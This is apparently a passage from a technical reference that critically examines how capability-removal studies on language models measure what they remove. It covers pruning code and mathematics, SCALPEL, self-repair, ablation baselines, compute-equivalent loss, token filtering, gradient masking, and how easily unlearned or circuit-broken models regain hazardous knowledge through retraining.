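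The losses would also be larger after correcting for chance. With a starting score of 40 percent and a chance floor of 25 percent, a relative drop of 6 percent becomes a chance-corrected drop of 16 percent, and a relative drop of 20 percent becomes 53 percent. Pruning for code may therefore have removed a noticeable part of the model's mathematical ability, so the result doesn't support the claim that the two abilities are nearly independent.

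### Does learning to code improve mathematics?

If code and mathematics share a skill, training a model on one should help it with the other. Researchers have tested this by changing models' training data, and their results seem to conflict.

*Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) used influence functions, which estimate how a model's answers would change if one training example had counted for slightly more. The model was an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, fine-tuned on a mixture of mathematics and programming problems. Examples from each domain made correct answers in the other more likely. Many programming examples had a sizeable influence on mathematics, but Python examples still had the most influence on Python problems.

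*What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) reports the opposite result. It trained mixture-of-experts models of several sizes from scratch, using a 10-trillion-token corpus. Scores on mathematics tests fell 14.38 percent overall when pure code was added.

Both results can be correct, because the second experiment kept the total number of training tokens fixed, so adding code meant leaving something else out. Suppose a page of mathematics raises a model's mathematics score by 3 units and a page of code raises it by 1. Replacing the page of mathematics with the page of code lowers the score by 2 units, even though the code helped. *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, by Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2025), calls this set-up competitive and uses it as one of two ways to mix language and code. A drop in a competitive experiment is evidence that code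 is less useful for mathematics than the text it replaced, but not that learning to code harms mathematics.

*What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* also suggests that the gains in earlier studies may have come partly from texts that combine code, ordinary language and mathematical structure, such as a worked solution with its calculations in Python. If so, some of the apparent transfer from code to mathematics came from mathematics already in the datasets labelled "code".

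One way to find what the two domains share is to alter the code and check whether training on it still improves reasoning. *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) tested this on five model families, using training code with the whitespace removed, the comments shuffled, or the program rewritten as pseudocode. Pruning experiments could use the same altered code. If deleting "mathematics neurons" hurt a model on ordinary programs but not on programs without comments, the overlap would probably lie in the comments.

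*Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. Training on programming problems improved programming but hurt mathematics, particularly in a base model that hadn't been trained to follow instructions. Training on puzzles about knights who always tell the truth and knaves who always lie improved mathematics but hurt programming.

The programming-trained model and the puzzle-trained model therefore show opposite patterns of results, which a single general reasoning ability can't explain. But some of the losses might come from how the models presented their answers. A base model that has just been trained to write programs may respond to an equation with a program, which a marking system that accepts only numbers would count as wrong.

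Evidence about training is only indirectly relevant to removal. Learning to program might help a model learn mathematics faster even if the two abilities end up in different neurons. Deletion experiments test more directly whether a trained model uses the same parts for both.

### How pruning studies handle code and mathematics

Some of the most relevant deletion experiments do not contrast code with mathematics. When Siam and colleagues pruned their mathematics and code models, they kept each subject out of the other's contrast set, citing earlier work suggesting that the two share underlying structures and that learning one can help with the other. MathNeuro similarly separated mathematics from reading comprehension and general knowledge.

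The decision made sense because Siam and colleagues wanted to preserve the target skill. If the code model's contrast set had included mathematics, neurons used for both subjects would have received lower scores, and pruning might have deleted neurons needed for code. But the decision limits what "task-specific" means in their results. A neuron that is equally active on mathematics and code, and quiet during conversation, would count as specific to mathematics in one model and could count as specific to code in the other.

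Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, tried to avoid choosing the categories in advance. They ran a varied set of prompts through three Qwen2.5 models and recorded how active each feed-forward neuron was on each prompt. An algorithm then sorted the neurons and the prompts into K matching groups, moving one neuron or prompt at a time to maximize

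average activation within groups × balance of group sizes

The balance term makes the algorithm less likely to produce one huge group and several tiny ones. The researchers named each group using language models' summaries of the prompts that activated it most strongly.

With five groups, the 3-billion-parameter model had a single group for "Math & Code". The other four were for writing, role-playing, information retrieval and languages other than English. With 10 groups, algorithmic programming had its own group, and with 20 it split into several, including one for code analysis and debugging and another for software and system programming. Groups for programming, mathematics and science were always close together on the researchers' map of the neurons.

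Whether mathematics and code are one module or two depends on how many modules the researcher asks for. Asking for more does capture real differences between kinds of prompts. In the 7-billion-parameter model, a simple classifier used only the average activity of each module to sort prompts into seven categories, with coding and mathematics as separate categories. It was right 60 percent of the time with five modules and 82 percent with 20.

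However, the method can't measure how much the two subjects share, because it assigns every neuron to exactly one group. A neuron that is equally useful for algebra and Python will appear on the final map as belonging to only one of them. Yu, Li and colleagues also did not claim to have tested the groups by removing one subject's neurons and checking performance on the other. Groups of neurons that are active together may still depend on each other.

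### One subject can use several sets of experts

Mixture-of-experts models are already divided into expert blocks, but even a single subject, such as mathematics or code, doesn't have one fixed set of experts.

*Domain-Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations* (2025) deleted half the experts in each layer of two very large DeepSeek models. It used a few examples from a domain to decide which experts to keep, and compared several kinds of example: questions alone, the model's own answers alone, questions with correct answers, and ordinary training text from the same domain. Even within one domain, the models used notably different experts for different kinds of example. Relying on a single example also worked poorly, because the choice of experts then reflected that example's peculiarities.

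If a researcher represents mathematics with exam questions and code with complete programs, the two sets differ in subject, but also in that one contains questions and the other answers. Some of the measured separability could come from the second difference. Using questions for both subjects, or worked solutions for both, would avoid that.

A low score can also result from a poor method of choosing experts. Jha (2026), in *Half the Experts, All the Code*, pruned two recent open-weight models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B, using five selection strategies. Half the experts could be removed from either model with no statistically detectable loss on the main code-writing test, and nearly all the damage was to abilities outside coding. But the best strategy for one model did significantly worse on the other, whose own best strategy failed completely on the first model when more experts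 were removed.

Jha showed that a different choice of experts could preserve coding in that model. Someone who had tried only the wrong strategy might have concluded that coding was entangled with everything else. The result doesn't show whether coding can survive without mathematics, though, because the half of the experts that remained may well include ones that serve both.

### Shared machinery or a badly drawn boundary?

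A low separability percentage could mean that two tasks use the same parts of the model, or that the researcher has misclassified some of the text. For code versus general text, misclassification explains a good part of the shortfall. If the measured figure was 75 percent and the corrected one is between 83 and 93, then code in the general text accounts for 8 to 18 of the missing 25 points. For Python versus code in general, misclassification accounts for only a few points, and shared parts of the model are a much more likely explanation.

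Developers can also set the boundary before training. *Modular pretraining enables access control* describes GRAM, a method that confines selected training data to removable modules. In one experiment, an 800-million-parameter model learned general text, ordinary code and scientific papers in its main part, while separate modules held virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialized code. By switching modules on or off, the researchers could match any of five models trained on differently filtered data. In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the gap between what the model kept and what it lost grew with scale.

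The distinction between ordinary and specialized code is finer than the one between Python and code, yet this model could lose one kind of code and keep the other. This shows that similar subject matter is not enough to make two abilities inseparable. It doesn't show that an ordinary model has such a division, because training created the one in this model. The low Python figures may reflect how OPT and Galactica happened to learn, and the pruning method, more than any necessary connection between programming languages.

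Separating the datasets cleanly still does not show which ability the model has lost. Pochinkov and Schoots note that their pruning for code might have removed knowledge of programming principles, or only the ability to handle text formatted like a program. In the second case, most of the knowledge would still be available in another form. A researcher could check by asking the pruned model to explain in plain English what a short algorithm does, or to carry out its steps by hand.

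The same check would help with mathematics. Suppose pruning for code lowers a model's score on word problems. If the model does equally badly whether it must solve them in words or may write a program, it has probably lost something that both subjects need. If it does badly only with programs, its mathematical ability may be intact. To measure the overlap, a researcher would prune separate copies of one model for code and for mathematics, then test every copy on both subjects, with problems in both formats. The retain set for code would need mathematics without programs, and the retain set for mathematics would need programs that involve hardly any arithmetic.

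## Do the percentages compare across models?

Researchers have used removal percentages to argue that larger models are more modular, and that a training technique called dropout makes neurons more specialized. These claims are harder to test than claims about two methods on one model, because models differ in their starting scores, their design and how they respond to damage. (Calculations in this section are this reference's own unless a source is named.)

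### Are larger models more separable?

In Pochinkov's 2023 experiments, separability was higher in the larger OPT and Galactica models than in the smaller ones. The separability of code and general text rose modestly, from 45–65 percent to 65–75 percent. The separability of Python and code in general rose more steeply, from under 10 percent at 125 million parameters to 25–35 percent at 6.7 billion. In the smallest models, pruning for Python looked almost the same as random pruning. Pochinkov and Schoots also found their method less selective in smaller models, and left the reason to future work.

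One possible reason is that a larger model has more neurons, so it can dedicate some of them to Python. Another is that small models start with lower scores, so they have less room to fall. Suppose no model can fall below 10 percent accuracy on code, because some tokens are very easy to predict. A small model that starts at 50 percent keeps a fifth of its score even after losing all its ability, so its gap can't exceed 80 points. For a large model that starts at 75 percent, the limit is about 87 points.

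The floor has a bigger effect on the separability percentage. Let φ be the floor as a fraction of the starting score, and suppose it is the same for both datasets. The trajectory then runs from (1, 1) to (φ, φ) instead of to (0, 0). If a straight line joins its end to zero,

measured separability = (1 − φ)² × separability with the floor subtracted

Suppose φ is 0.1 in a large model. The floor alone could explain a rise from 55 to 70 percent only if φ were 0.2 in the small model, meaning that the small model started with half the large one's accuracy. It could explain a rise from 10 to 30 percent only if the small model started with about a fifth of the large one's accuracy, or 15 percent if the large one started at 75. That is implausible because nearly a third of OPT's code tokens are whitespace. The floor could therefore explain part of the trend for code and general text, but probably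 not most of the trend for Python.

The evidence for either trend is weak, however. Each family had only three sizes, and if size made no difference, three scores would still be in ascending order by chance one time in six. The choice of scale can also reverse the ranking of two sizes, as it did for the 1.5B and 7B Qwen mathematics models.

### Does dropout make neurons more specialized?

Dropout silences a random share of a network's neurons at each training step, so that the network can't depend too heavily on any one of them. Pochinkov and Schoots expected it to make models more redundant and therefore harder to separate. They found the opposite. Pythia, the only language model they tested that had no dropout in training, had the smallest gap for feed-forward pruning. It was also the only one in which feed-forward pruning had no advantage over attention pruning:

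| | OPT-1.3B | Galactica-1.3B | RoBERTa-355M | Pythia-1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout rate | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | none |
| Activation function | ReLU | GeLU | GeLU | GeLU |
| Constants (biases) in the layers | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Training task | next token | next token | hidden words | next token |
| Feed-forward gap minus attention gap | 31.2 | 10.7 | 16.8 | −0.4 |

Pochinkov and Schoots suggested that dropout makes neurons more task-specific, and that adding it to attention neurons might make those neurons more task-specific too. They noted that this idea fits earlier evidence that dropout suppresses superposition, in which a network stores several features in the same neurons.

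Four models are too few to establish this. If dropout had no effect, the one model trained without it would still come last one time in four. Something other than dropout must have a large effect, because OPT and Galactica had the same dropout rate but differ by about 20 points in the last row of the table, compared with 11 between Galactica and Pythia.

The activation function may be one reason the models differ. ReLU turns every negative value into zero, while GeLU lets small negative values through. In 2023 Pochinkov noticed that a few of OPT's feed-forward neurons were much more specialized for code than the rest, while Galactica's specialization scores were more evenly spread. He suspected that the cause was OPT's biases, most of which push activations down, or its use of ReLU. Dropout can't explain this difference, because both models had it.

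Pythia's layers are also arranged differently from OPT's. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) describes Pythia as a parallel-attention model, which means that the attention and feed-forward parts of a layer process the same input in parallel. In OPT, the feed-forward part receives the attention part's output. This difference could easily affect which part is easier to prune selectively. The families also differ in their tokenizers and training data. Pythia was trained on the Pile, which was also used as the retain set.

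A fair test would compare models that are identical except for dropout. Liu, Bauer and Manning trained such models for *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (2025), including Pythia models with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters. The models without dropout were better at predicting text and judging grammar. They also tried to change individual facts in BERT, an older model that fills in hidden words. The editing method MEND worked better on the BERT model trained without dropout, and ReFT worked equally well on both.

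Liu and colleagues suggest that dropout makes a model store several independent copies of a fact, so its knowledge is less localized. This seems to contradict Pochinkov and Schoots, but both could be right. If a model stores a fact about Python in two neurons that are active only on code, the fact is harder to edit, but code is still easy to separate from general text.

Liu and colleagues didn't test selective pruning, but they released their models, so someone else could. Ideally, a researcher would train at least three copies with no dropout, three with dropout only in the feed-forward layers, and three with dropout only in attention. If dropout made no difference, all three copies with it would score higher than all three without it only one time in 20. Because dropout lowers accuracy, the researcher would also have to stop some training runs early so that all the copies had about the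 same accuracy before pruning.

### SCALPEL: one method, six models

Fu, Duan and Cai (2026), in *SCALPEL*, applied the same removal method to six models, all much newer than OPT. SCALPEL doesn't delete anything. It uses LoRA to add a small trained correction to each weight matrix W:

W + (α/r) · B · A

A and B are narrow matrices, and the rank r is the number of independent directions in which the correction can act. Fu and colleagues set r to 2 and α to 16 in their main experiments. They think of a capability as a few such directions spread across many layers rather than as a set of neurons.

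Each training example consists of a prompt, a right answer and a wrong one. For "What do bees make?", the answers are "honey" and "milk". Training pushes down the quantity

log p(right answer) − log p(wrong answer)

along with three penalties, which discourage changes to the model's processing of general text, large corrections, and corrections spread over many weights. The aim is to make the two answers equally likely. But the formula doesn't stop there, because its value keeps falling as the wrong answer becomes more likely than the right one.

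Fu and colleagues compared SCALPEL with eight baselines on a single model, Llama-3.2-1B. Each baseline used a different method to find important components, then added noise to them. One task was to complete sentences such as "Alice gave a book to" with the right name. SCALPEL lowered accuracy by 43 points and raised perplexity on general text only from 11.1 to 11.2. The strongest baseline lowered accuracy by 38 points but raised perplexity to 104. Since the model and the test were the same, this is good evidence that SCALPEL is more selective than adding noise.

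For the comparison across models, the target was common-sense reasoning:

| Model | Fall in accuracy | Questions lost, out of 39 |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 0.38 | 15 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.36 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 0.28 | 11 |
| GLM-4-9B | 0.15 | 6 |
| Gemma3-2B | 0.13 | 5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.10 | 4 |

Fu and colleagues don't give the number of test questions, but their results reveal it. Each task had 200 to 400 examples, a tenth of them for testing, and 39 is the only size up to 40 that fits all the common-sense results. (The moral-reasoning results fit 36 questions.)

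With so few questions, the order of neighbouring models means little. Ministral and Llama differ by one question, and the bottom three models by two. The difference between Ministral and Qwen3 is probably real, but its 95 percent interval runs from about 10 to 46 points even in the most favourable case, where the edits only turned right answers into wrong ones.

The falls also don't show how much of the ability each model lost, because the comparison leaves out their starting scores. A model that guesses between two answers is right half the time. If Qwen3 started at 95 percent, a fall of 10 points removed 22 percent of its above-chance score. If it started at 60 percent, the same fall removed all of it. The first case is more likely because the questions are easy, but the results aren't enough to confirm it.

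An appendix gives starting scores for one model, the version of Llama-3.2-1B trained to follow instructions. Its common-sense accuracy fell from 94.9 to 56.4 percent, a relative drop of 41 percent, or 86 percent after correcting for a 50 percent chance floor. That floor may be wrong, however, because the intact model scored only 19.4 percent on metacognition and 12.2 percent on multimodal understanding, far below what guessing between two equally attractive answers would give. Either Fu and colleagues scored these tasks differently, or some other feature of the wrong answers, such as being more common words, made the model more likely to choose them.

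Some scores also fell well below 50 percent after the edit. Mathematics went from 100 percent to zero, and moral reasoning from 94.4 to 19.4 percent. If the mathematics test had two choices, a score of zero is over-removal, and the edited model could still tell the answers apart. The moral reasoning score may have fallen simply because the edited model favoured "no", since the choices are "yes" and "no" and "yes" is usually right in the published examples. In one example, the intact model gave "yes" only 1.4 percentage points more probability than "no", so a tiny change could have flipped its answer.

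Llama's result also depends on the experiment. It lost 14 common-sense questions in the comparison of six models, but only 8 when Fu and colleagues restricted the edit to the ten most important components. A loss of 8 would rank it below DeepSeek-R1. The instruction-trained version lost 15, but its average score on a broad set of tasks also fell from 0.50 to 0.38. In the six-model comparison, Llama's average fell by only 0.03.

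Fu and colleagues also varied the rank of the correction. On common sense, rank 2 lowered accuracy by 0.21, while ranks 1, 4 and 8 each lowered it by 0.03. They concluded that two directions are enough to disable most capabilities. But the difference between 0.03 and 0.21 is only seven questions, and a rank-8 correction can do anything a rank-2 correction can. The training settings may explain why rank 8 lowered accuracy less. If α stayed at 16, the multiplier α/r fell from 8 at rank 2 to 2 at rank 8, so the same values of A and B had a quarter of the effect.

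A similar problem could affect the comparison of the six models. Fu and colleagues didn't tune the method for each one, and the same training may change some models more than others. Qwen3's small drop could mean its common sense is hard to isolate, or just that it needed more training. To find out, researchers could train every model until it had lost the same amount of general ability, then compare how much common sense each had lost.

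### When a model compensates for damage

Deleting part of a model can change how later parts behave in ways that partly make up for the loss. Researchers call this self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied it in Google DeepMind's 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, using 1,209 factual prompts. The study replaced the output of one layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts, and measured the effect on the score of the model's preferred next token.

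After a layer was removed, a later attention layer sometimes contributed more to the token's score than before. Some late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the leading token's score, also lowered it less. These responses were strongest when the removed layer was in the middle of the model, and there they restored about 70 percent of the lost score. Removing a layer that had contributed 10 units would therefore lower the score by only about 3.

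Some researchers had suspected that dropout taught models to self-repair by forcing them to cope with missing neurons. But this Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so self-repair doesn't require it. McGrath and colleagues didn't test whether dropout makes self-repair stronger.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama-7B after removing single attention heads. Its strength varied widely between heads and even between tokens, and sometimes the model overcorrected and did better without the head. Part of the repair came from normalization, which rescales a model's internal values to a standard size. Removing a head usually makes these values smaller overall, so the rescaling amplifies what is left. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this alone offsets about 30 percent of a head's direct contribution, though they call the figure a rough guide.

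Since self-repair depends on the later layers and on normalization, there is no reason to expect it to be equally strong in every model. Suppose that deleting some neurons would cost a model 60 points on code and 20 on text if nothing compensated. One model restores 70 percent of both losses, and another restores 40 percent:

| | Code lost | Text lost | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No self-repair | 60 | 20 | 40 |
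| 70 percent restored | 18 | 6 | 12 |
| 40 percent restored | 36 | 12 | 24 |

After the same number of deletions, the second model has twice the gap of the first. But both lose three points on code for every point on text, so they are at different places on the same pruning trajectory. Comparing them at the same loss on text would show no difference. If self-repair instead reduced the loss on text more than the loss on code, the trajectory would change, and the model would look more separable.

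It is unclear how much of this applies to heavy pruning, which may also delete the neurons that do the repairing. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) points out that a single deletion can't show whether a repair comes from a backup that switches on or from a part that always responds in proportion to its input. To tell them apart, a researcher has to vary the size of the disturbance and see how the response changes.

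### Zeros, averages and borrowed values

The size of the disturbance also depends on what replaces the deleted part. Pochinkov and Schoots set activations to zero. Other researchers replace them with the neuron's average activation (mean ablation) or its activation on a different input (resample ablation, a form of activation patching). If a neuron's average activation is 5 and its activation on a particular token is 6, zeroing changes the activation by 6, while mean ablation changes it by only 1.

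Neurons in different models have different typical activations, so setting neurons to zero can be a mild change in one model and a drastic one in another. Most neurons in the models that Pochinkov and Schoots pruned are usually at zero, but some attention neurons have two typical values, so zero may be unusual for them. Zeroing might therefore make attention neurons look harder to separate than they are. Pochinkov and Schoots tried to compensate for each neuron's average activation, but this didn't work well in early tests on attention neurons.

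Zeroing can even appear to help a model. Rushing and Nanda found that zeroing an attention head in the smallest Pythia model they tested sometimes raised the score of the correct token, even though the head had been contributing to that score. The head was in the last layer, so only the change in normalization could have caused the rise. They recommend avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalization fixed.

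Other percentages depend on the replacement too. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) re-examined a circuit, a small set of components that earlier researchers had identified as responsible for choosing the right name in sentences like the one about Alice's book. The circuit's faithfulness is the percentage of the model's performance that remains when researchers ablate everything else. Resample ablation gave systematically lower percentages than mean ablation, and some combinations of methodological choices gave results above 100 percent or below zero. The percentage under mean ablation also rose as researchers used more texts to calculate the averages.

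The choice of replacement values can also change the baseline score. In one test in *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), the baseline was about zero when researchers swapped in values from another input, but about 0.5 when they used zeros. They corrected for this by doubling the score and subtracting 1. Several methods that had worked well with swapped values did much worse with zeros.

Swapping in values has its own weakness because it tests only what differs between the two inputs. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) gives an example where both programs in each pair used the same variable name. The part of the model that copied the name did the same thing for both, so swapping its activations had no effect, even though the model needed that part to finish the line.

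The choice of replacement value sometimes hardly matters. Roll and colleagues found that replacing language models' weights with the average of the whole weight matrix had almost the same effect as replacing them with zero, because that average was tiny compared with the weights. This is reassuring for studies that damage weights, but it may not apply to studies that replace activations, whose average can be far from zero.

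Researchers can check how much the choice of replacement value matters by repeating an experiment with a different one, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) does with mean ablation. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) uses all three kinds of replacement on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. With swapped values, ablating the top 0.1 percent of neurons for language tasks lowered accuracy by 19.6 points on those tasks and by 0.4 points on other tasks. The ratio is 49, but it would halve if the smaller drop were 0.8 points, so the two drops are a sounder basis for comparing models than their ratio. A researcher ranking several models by separability could run the same check on each and report the ranking only if every replacement gives the same order.

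## Is there a unit that compares better than a percentage?

Suppose pruning leaves a large model as bad at programming as an ordinary model trained with a hundredth of the compute. That comparison needs neither a zero point nor a perfect score, so it could apply to models with very different starting scores. Researchers have begun to describe removal this way, and also by how much retraining it takes to undo. (Calculations in this section are this reference's own unless a source is named.)

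### Measuring a loss in training compute

Finding a compute-equivalent loss takes four steps:

1. Train several ordinary models on unfiltered data, each with a different amount of compute.
2. Measure their prediction loss on text from the target domain, and fit a curve of loss against compute.
3. Measure the altered model's loss on the same text, and find the amount of compute at which an ordinary model would do equally badly.
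4. Divide the compute that went into the altered model by that amount.

A common form for the curve is

L = E + a · C^(−b)

where C is compute and a and b are constants. E is the irreducible loss, which no amount of training can remove because text is never fully predictable. The rest, L − E, is the reducible loss. If an alteration multiplies the reducible loss by r, the compute ratio is r^(1/b).

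Because b is usually small, a modest change in loss corresponds to a large compute ratio. If b is 0.05, a 10 percent rise in reducible loss is equivalent to training with 6.7 times less compute (1.1^20), but this doesn't mean the model is 6.7 times worse at anything. If b is 0.1, the same rise is equivalent to training with 2.6 times less compute.

Finding the matching model depends only on which losses are higher and which are lower. Two models with equal loss in nats per token also have equal perplexity and equal bits per byte, so the matching model is the same on all three scales, whereas a removal percentage would change. This unit therefore avoids the problem of differences that disappear on another scale, as long as the altered model's loss falls between those of ordinary models that someone has trained.

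### Filtering out medicine token by token

Neil Rathi and Alec Radford used this unit to report the 7,000-fold slowdown in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They chose medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages. A classifier marked the medical tokens. In one version of the method, those tokens stay in the model's input, but the model isn't trained to predict them. The other version, called token removal, replaces them with a placeholder.

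Filtering tokens is more precise than discarding whole documents. Only about 23 percent of the documents contained no medical tokens, and about half of the tokens in documents classified as medical weren't medical.

For the largest models, the slowdown on medical text was about 30-fold with document filtering and over 7,000-fold with token removal. If b were 0.05, a 7,000-fold slowdown would correspond to a 56 percent rise in reducible loss. On two medical exams, both kinds of filtering left models near chance, so the exams show much less of the difference between the methods than the compute ratios do.

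### Selective Gradient Masking

Filters miss things, and any target text that a filter misses trains the model in the usual way. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed Selective Gradient Masking to limit the effect of those mistakes. It reserves a small part of each layer for the target knowledge: one of the 32 attention heads, and 64 of the 2,048 or 4,096 feed-forward neurons in their main experiments. During training, it handles text according to its label:

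| Label | Parts that process the text | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Target subject | All | Only the reserved ones |
| Other subjects | All except the reserved ones | Only the unreserved ones |
| No label | All | All |

After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero. This does little damage to the model's other abilities because it has already learned to process ordinary text without those weights. Selective pruning requires searching a trained model for the right neurons, but here the training process determines where the knowledge is stored.

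The researchers first tried to remove Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They left some of the Spanish unlabelled to imitate a filter's mistakes. With 1 percent of it unlabelled, the model was almost as bad at Spanish as one that had never seen any. An ordinary model whose filter missed the same 1 percent was noticeably better at Spanish. Removing Spanish also made the model slightly worse at English, about as good as the filtered model was 80 percent of the way through training.

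The method tolerates missing labels because, once labelled examples have established Spanish in the reserved weights, unlabelled Spanish text mostly changes those same weights and tends to reinforce Spanish there.

Shilov and colleagues measured what escaped by converting loss into an amount of data. They trained ordinary models on all the English stories plus varying amounts of Spanish, to see how Spanish loss fell with exposure. With 20 percent of the Spanish unlabelled, the masked model had seen 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens, but its loss matched that of an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000. The leakage was therefore

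965,000/144,000,000 = 0.7 percent

For data filtering, leakage is 100 percent by definition. For the method tested in the 64-million-parameter model, leakage stayed between 0.5 and 2 percent with up to 40 percent of the Spanish unlabelled. Smaller models leaked more, which is encouraging because it suggests that leakage falls as models grow, but the smallest model had 8 million parameters and even the largest is tiny by current standards.

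These leakage figures may be too low. Deleting weights can make Spanish words extremely improbable, which raises the loss even if some knowledge remains. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in their other results by adjusting the overall probability of each token in the vocabulary, but they didn't do so when they calculated leakage.

### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

The second experiment used a 254-million-parameter model and English Wikipedia, where articles about biology supplied 3.7 percent of the tokens. Shilov and colleagues compared masking with a weak filter, which removed the biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. They reported how much less compute an ordinary model would have needed to reach the same loss. The table adds the equivalent ratios:

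| Test text | Weak filter | Strict filter | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% (20-fold) | 96% (25-fold) | 99% (100-fold) |
| Related subjects | 7% (1.1-fold) | 67% (3-fold) | 38% (1.6-fold) |
| Other subjects | −10% | −15% | 5% |

Masking removed more biology than the strict filter and preserved more of the related subjects. On everything else, it reduced performance by the equivalent of 5 percent of compute (6 percent elsewhere in the paper). The filters improved performance on other subjects because those subjects made up a larger share of the training text while total compute stayed the same.

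Shilov and colleagues describe masking as only slightly better than filtering at removing biology. Their compute-equivalent losses, 99 percent for masking and 96 percent for filtering, look close as percentages, but as ratios they are 100-fold and 25-fold, a factor of four apart. Rounding matters too, since anything from 67-fold to 200-fold rounds to 99 percent. Compute-equivalent losses are easier to compare as ratios because percentages squeeze all the large losses into the last few points.

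### When the loss is off the curve

A more serious problem with the 100-fold figure is that it depends on extending the curve to smaller models than any that were trained. In both studies, training data grew in proportion to model size, so compute grew with the square of the number of parameters. The largest ordinary model in the Wikipedia experiment used only 56 times as much compute as the smallest, a range that includes the 20-fold and 25-fold results but not the 100-fold one.

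The same is true of the 7,000-fold slowdown. The models range from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, a factor of about 890 in compute. A 7,000-fold slowdown would match an ordinary model with about 22 million parameters, which is below that range. Unless Rathi and Radford used a smaller baseline that they don't mention, their results directly support only a slowdown of more than 890-fold.

Extending the curve probably exaggerates the ratio. Shilov and colleagues fitted a curve without an irreducible loss, which is a straight line on logarithmic axes, and Rathi and Radford also used straight lines. With an irreducible loss, the true curve gets steeper on those axes as compute shrinks, so a smaller cut in compute is enough to reach a given higher loss. Suppose the irreducible loss E is 1.5, the exponent b is 0.1, and the full-sized ordinary model has a loss of 3. An altered model with a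 loss of 4 would then match an ordinary model with 1/165 of the compute, but a straight line with the right slope at the starting point would give 1/315.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar difficulty in predicting test scores from the amount of reinforcement learning. Two curves of different shapes fitted the observed scores well, but which one better predicted later scores depended on the training run and the test.

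Adding the missing models would take little compute because they are small. An ordinary model with 13 million parameters would use about 1/19,500 of the compute of Rathi and Radford's largest model, and would extend the measured range to include a 7,000-fold slowdown.

### How much retraining brings the ability back?

Loss immediately after removal doesn't show whether knowledge is gone or just hard to reach. Rathi and Radford also applied RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles internal activations, to an unfiltered model. The resulting model's loss on medical text was 10.73, about three times that of the model trained with token removal. Guessing evenly among the roughly 100,000 tokens in the vocabulary would give 11.5. By this measure, RMU had destroyed almost all of the model's ability to predict medical text, but the model needed less retraining than any of the filtered models to catch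 up with the intact one.

Relearning cost is the amount of retraining needed to restore the original performance. Any model can learn from text about the target subject, so the number is informative only beside a reference model that never had the knowledge:

relearning ratio = (retraining the altered model needs)/(retraining the reference model needs)

A ratio of 100 percent means the altered model has no head start. The published results for RMU give these ratios:

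| Model and target | Reference model | Relearning ratio for RMU |
|---|---|---|
| 254 million parameters, biology | Weak filter | 15% |
| 254 million parameters, biology | Strict filter | 14% |
| 1.8 billion parameters, medicine | Document filter | 67% |
| 1.8 billion parameters, medicine | No training on predicting medical tokens | 33% |
| 1.8 billion parameters, medicine | Token removal | 8% |

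In the medical experiment, the same unlearned model's relearning ratio ranges from 8 to 67 percent, because the filters left different amounts of medicine in the reference models' training data. A relearning ratio therefore needs a clear description of its reference model, just as a removal percentage needs a clear floor.

In the biology experiment, RMU's effect disappeared after retraining on 13 million biology tokens, less than a tenth of the roughly 137 million in the whole training set. The effects of strict filtering and masking each took 92 million tokens to disappear, about two thirds of that total, and the effect of weak filtering took 85 million. The small gap between 85 and 92 million could come from how often the researchers checked, because the published step counts are all multiples of 25, and 25 steps cover about 6.5 million tokens.

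A masked model might also relearn slowly because it is slightly worse in general. Shilov and colleagues tested this by retraining earlier checkpoints of the filtered models, chosen so that their loss on other subjects was close to the masked model's. In that comparison, the masked model took about as long to relearn as the weakly filtered one, so general damage doesn't explain most of its resistance.

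### Retraining on unrelated text

Retraining on unrelated text is a useful test because it can't supply the missing facts. For *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some of them on data without documents about biological hazards. They compared these filtered models with models altered by circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to change the direction of its activations when it processes harmful text.

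Circuit breaking initially gave slightly lower scores than filtering on multiple-choice questions about hazards. After further training on Wikipedia text unrelated to the target, the circuit-broken models' scores quickly recovered, while the filtered models' scores didn't change. A percentage calculated before that training would have ranked circuit breaking above filtering, which is the wrong order for anyone worried about later modification.

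The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of text about the target subject. But they could still answer questions when the prompt contained a passage with the answer, so they lacked the facts rather than the ability to use them.

However, a model's score can recover even if its knowledge doesn't. Always picking the longest answer gets 46 percent on WMDP's biology questions, far above chance. When O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on deliberately false biology documents, scores often went up. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models better at exploiting clues in the questions. To reduce this problem, they used a set of 868 questions that other models could not answer from the options alone, and a separate test that scored each answer without showing the model the alternatives.

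The study of pruned Qwen models didn't give a reference model the same retraining. Doing so would help separate real recovery from this kind of improvement.

### Testing the measures themselves

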